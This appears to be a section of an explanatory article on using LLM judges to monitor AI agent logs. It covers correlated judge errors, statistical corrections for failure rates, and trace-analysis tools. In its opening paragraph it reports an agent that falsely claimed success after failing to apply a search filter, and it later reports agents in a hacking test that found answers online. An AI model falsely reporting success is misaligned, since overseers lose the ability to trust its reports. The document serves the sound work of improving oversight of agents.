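Many of the errors in *AgentRewardBench* occurred because the judge accepted the agent's account. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim.

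Two judges can also make the same mistake. The published counts for the airline tasks imply that seven of Sonnet's nine wrong flags were on tasks that GPT-5 also wrongly flagged. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about four. The sample is small, and some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, since Amazon's team agreed with a few of them. But the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

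A second judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the company in the example adds another judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the second will flag 16 of the 20 failures the first missed. If they tend to miss the same failures, it might flag only five. In both cases, the second judge could add about 470 false alarms and 200 hours of reading.

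A company could use a judge from a different developer than the agent, though the airline results show that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. It could also hide the agent's reasoning and closing message from one judge, so that it must rely on the tool calls and their results. This would hide some useful admissions by the agent, so another judge should still read the full trace. Checking the finished booking or file is better still. Where no such check exists, having people read a random sample of traces may be the only way to find a failure that the agent and every judge missed.

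### Correcting the failure rate

A judge's flag rate isn't the failure rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. Let θ be the true failure rate, *d* the judge's detection rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. The share of traces it flags is

*f* = *d*θ + *a*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* derives it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* states it in terms of failures, as here. In the example, the filter flags 5.75% of traces, so the estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which matches the true failure rate.

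The team has to estimate *d* and *a* by comparing the judge with people, and when failures are rare, small errors in *a* change the corrected failure rate a lot. If the team estimates a false-alarm rate of 4.5% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate becomes 1.7%, and if it estimates 5.5%, the corrected rate becomes 0.3%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within half a point, people would have to check about 7,300 good traces, which is most of the traces.

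*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* adds a confidence interval that reflects this uncertainty and a method for choosing which cases people should label to narrow the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *d* − *a* is then close to zero.

A team that reads every flagged trace has a simpler option. It can count the failures that people confirm and add an estimate for the rest:

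total failures = confirmed failures + unflagged traces × (failures in the sample / size of the sample).

If reviewers confirm all 80 flagged failures and find one more in a sample of 300 of the 9,425 unflagged traces, the estimate is 80 + 9,425/300, or about 111 failures. It would be 80 if they found none in the sample and about 143 if they found two. The estimate is imprecise, but the team can make it without knowing the judge's false-alarm rate. The team still needs to allow for failures that its own reviewers miss.

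If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its flags alone. *Catching One in Five* points out that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have also checked some of the traces. The judge may be unable to detect the failures that occur.

Every correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its errors on 164 pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs. A company makes a similar assumption when it updates its agent but keeps using the judge's old error rates.

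### Tools for searching many traces

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, for the airline study. They gave it a written decision procedure, and its judges labelled each run as a match or not, with an explanation that cited evidence from the trace. A reviewer can check the cited passages before deciding whether to read the rest.

Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, and Revealer, from Apollo Research, are other recent tools for analysing logs. The tools use different formats, and Kirgis and colleagues want developers to make them compatible so that others can repeat an analysis. People from all three organizations co-wrote the paper, so they have some stake in the log analysis it promotes.

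Agent Debugger instead has an agent investigate the traces. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Agentic Harness Engineering* to improve a coding agent's harness. Agent Debugger stores each message of a trace in a separate file, and the investigating agent searches these files with ordinary command-line tools. The investigating agent compares several runs of the same task and writes a report on why they failed or succeeded. A summary of all the reports serves as the starting point, and the original traces remain available for checking.

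Another agent read this material and edited the harness. After ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The reports were probably useful, but this result doesn't show how often their explanations were right. The editing agent was bad at predicting which tasks its changes would break. All three agents used the same model, so they might have shared blind spots, though tests determined whether each run succeeded.

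A human reviewer could use the same layers, starting with the summary and opening a trace only to check a claim. This would save a lot of reading, but the reviewer would miss any failure the reports leave out.

### What organizations find in their logs

Organizations that review logs in bulk find serious problems, and Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from several of them. Staff at CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, discovered that agents in a hacking test had found the answers online. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found a scoring bug that had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%. Transluce improved an agent's score on a security test by 10% after installing software that the test environment lacked.

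These examples show that reading logs is worthwhile, and fixing one such problem can correct hundreds of results. But they are all cases where reviewers found the problem, and an organization needs planted failures or a random sample to estimate how many problems it missed.

Outsiders have even less evidence, because they often see only the scores. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs of their own tests as well, or to give independent evaluators access to them when privacy or trade secrets prevent publication. Some leaderboards for coding agents have begun to publish their logs.
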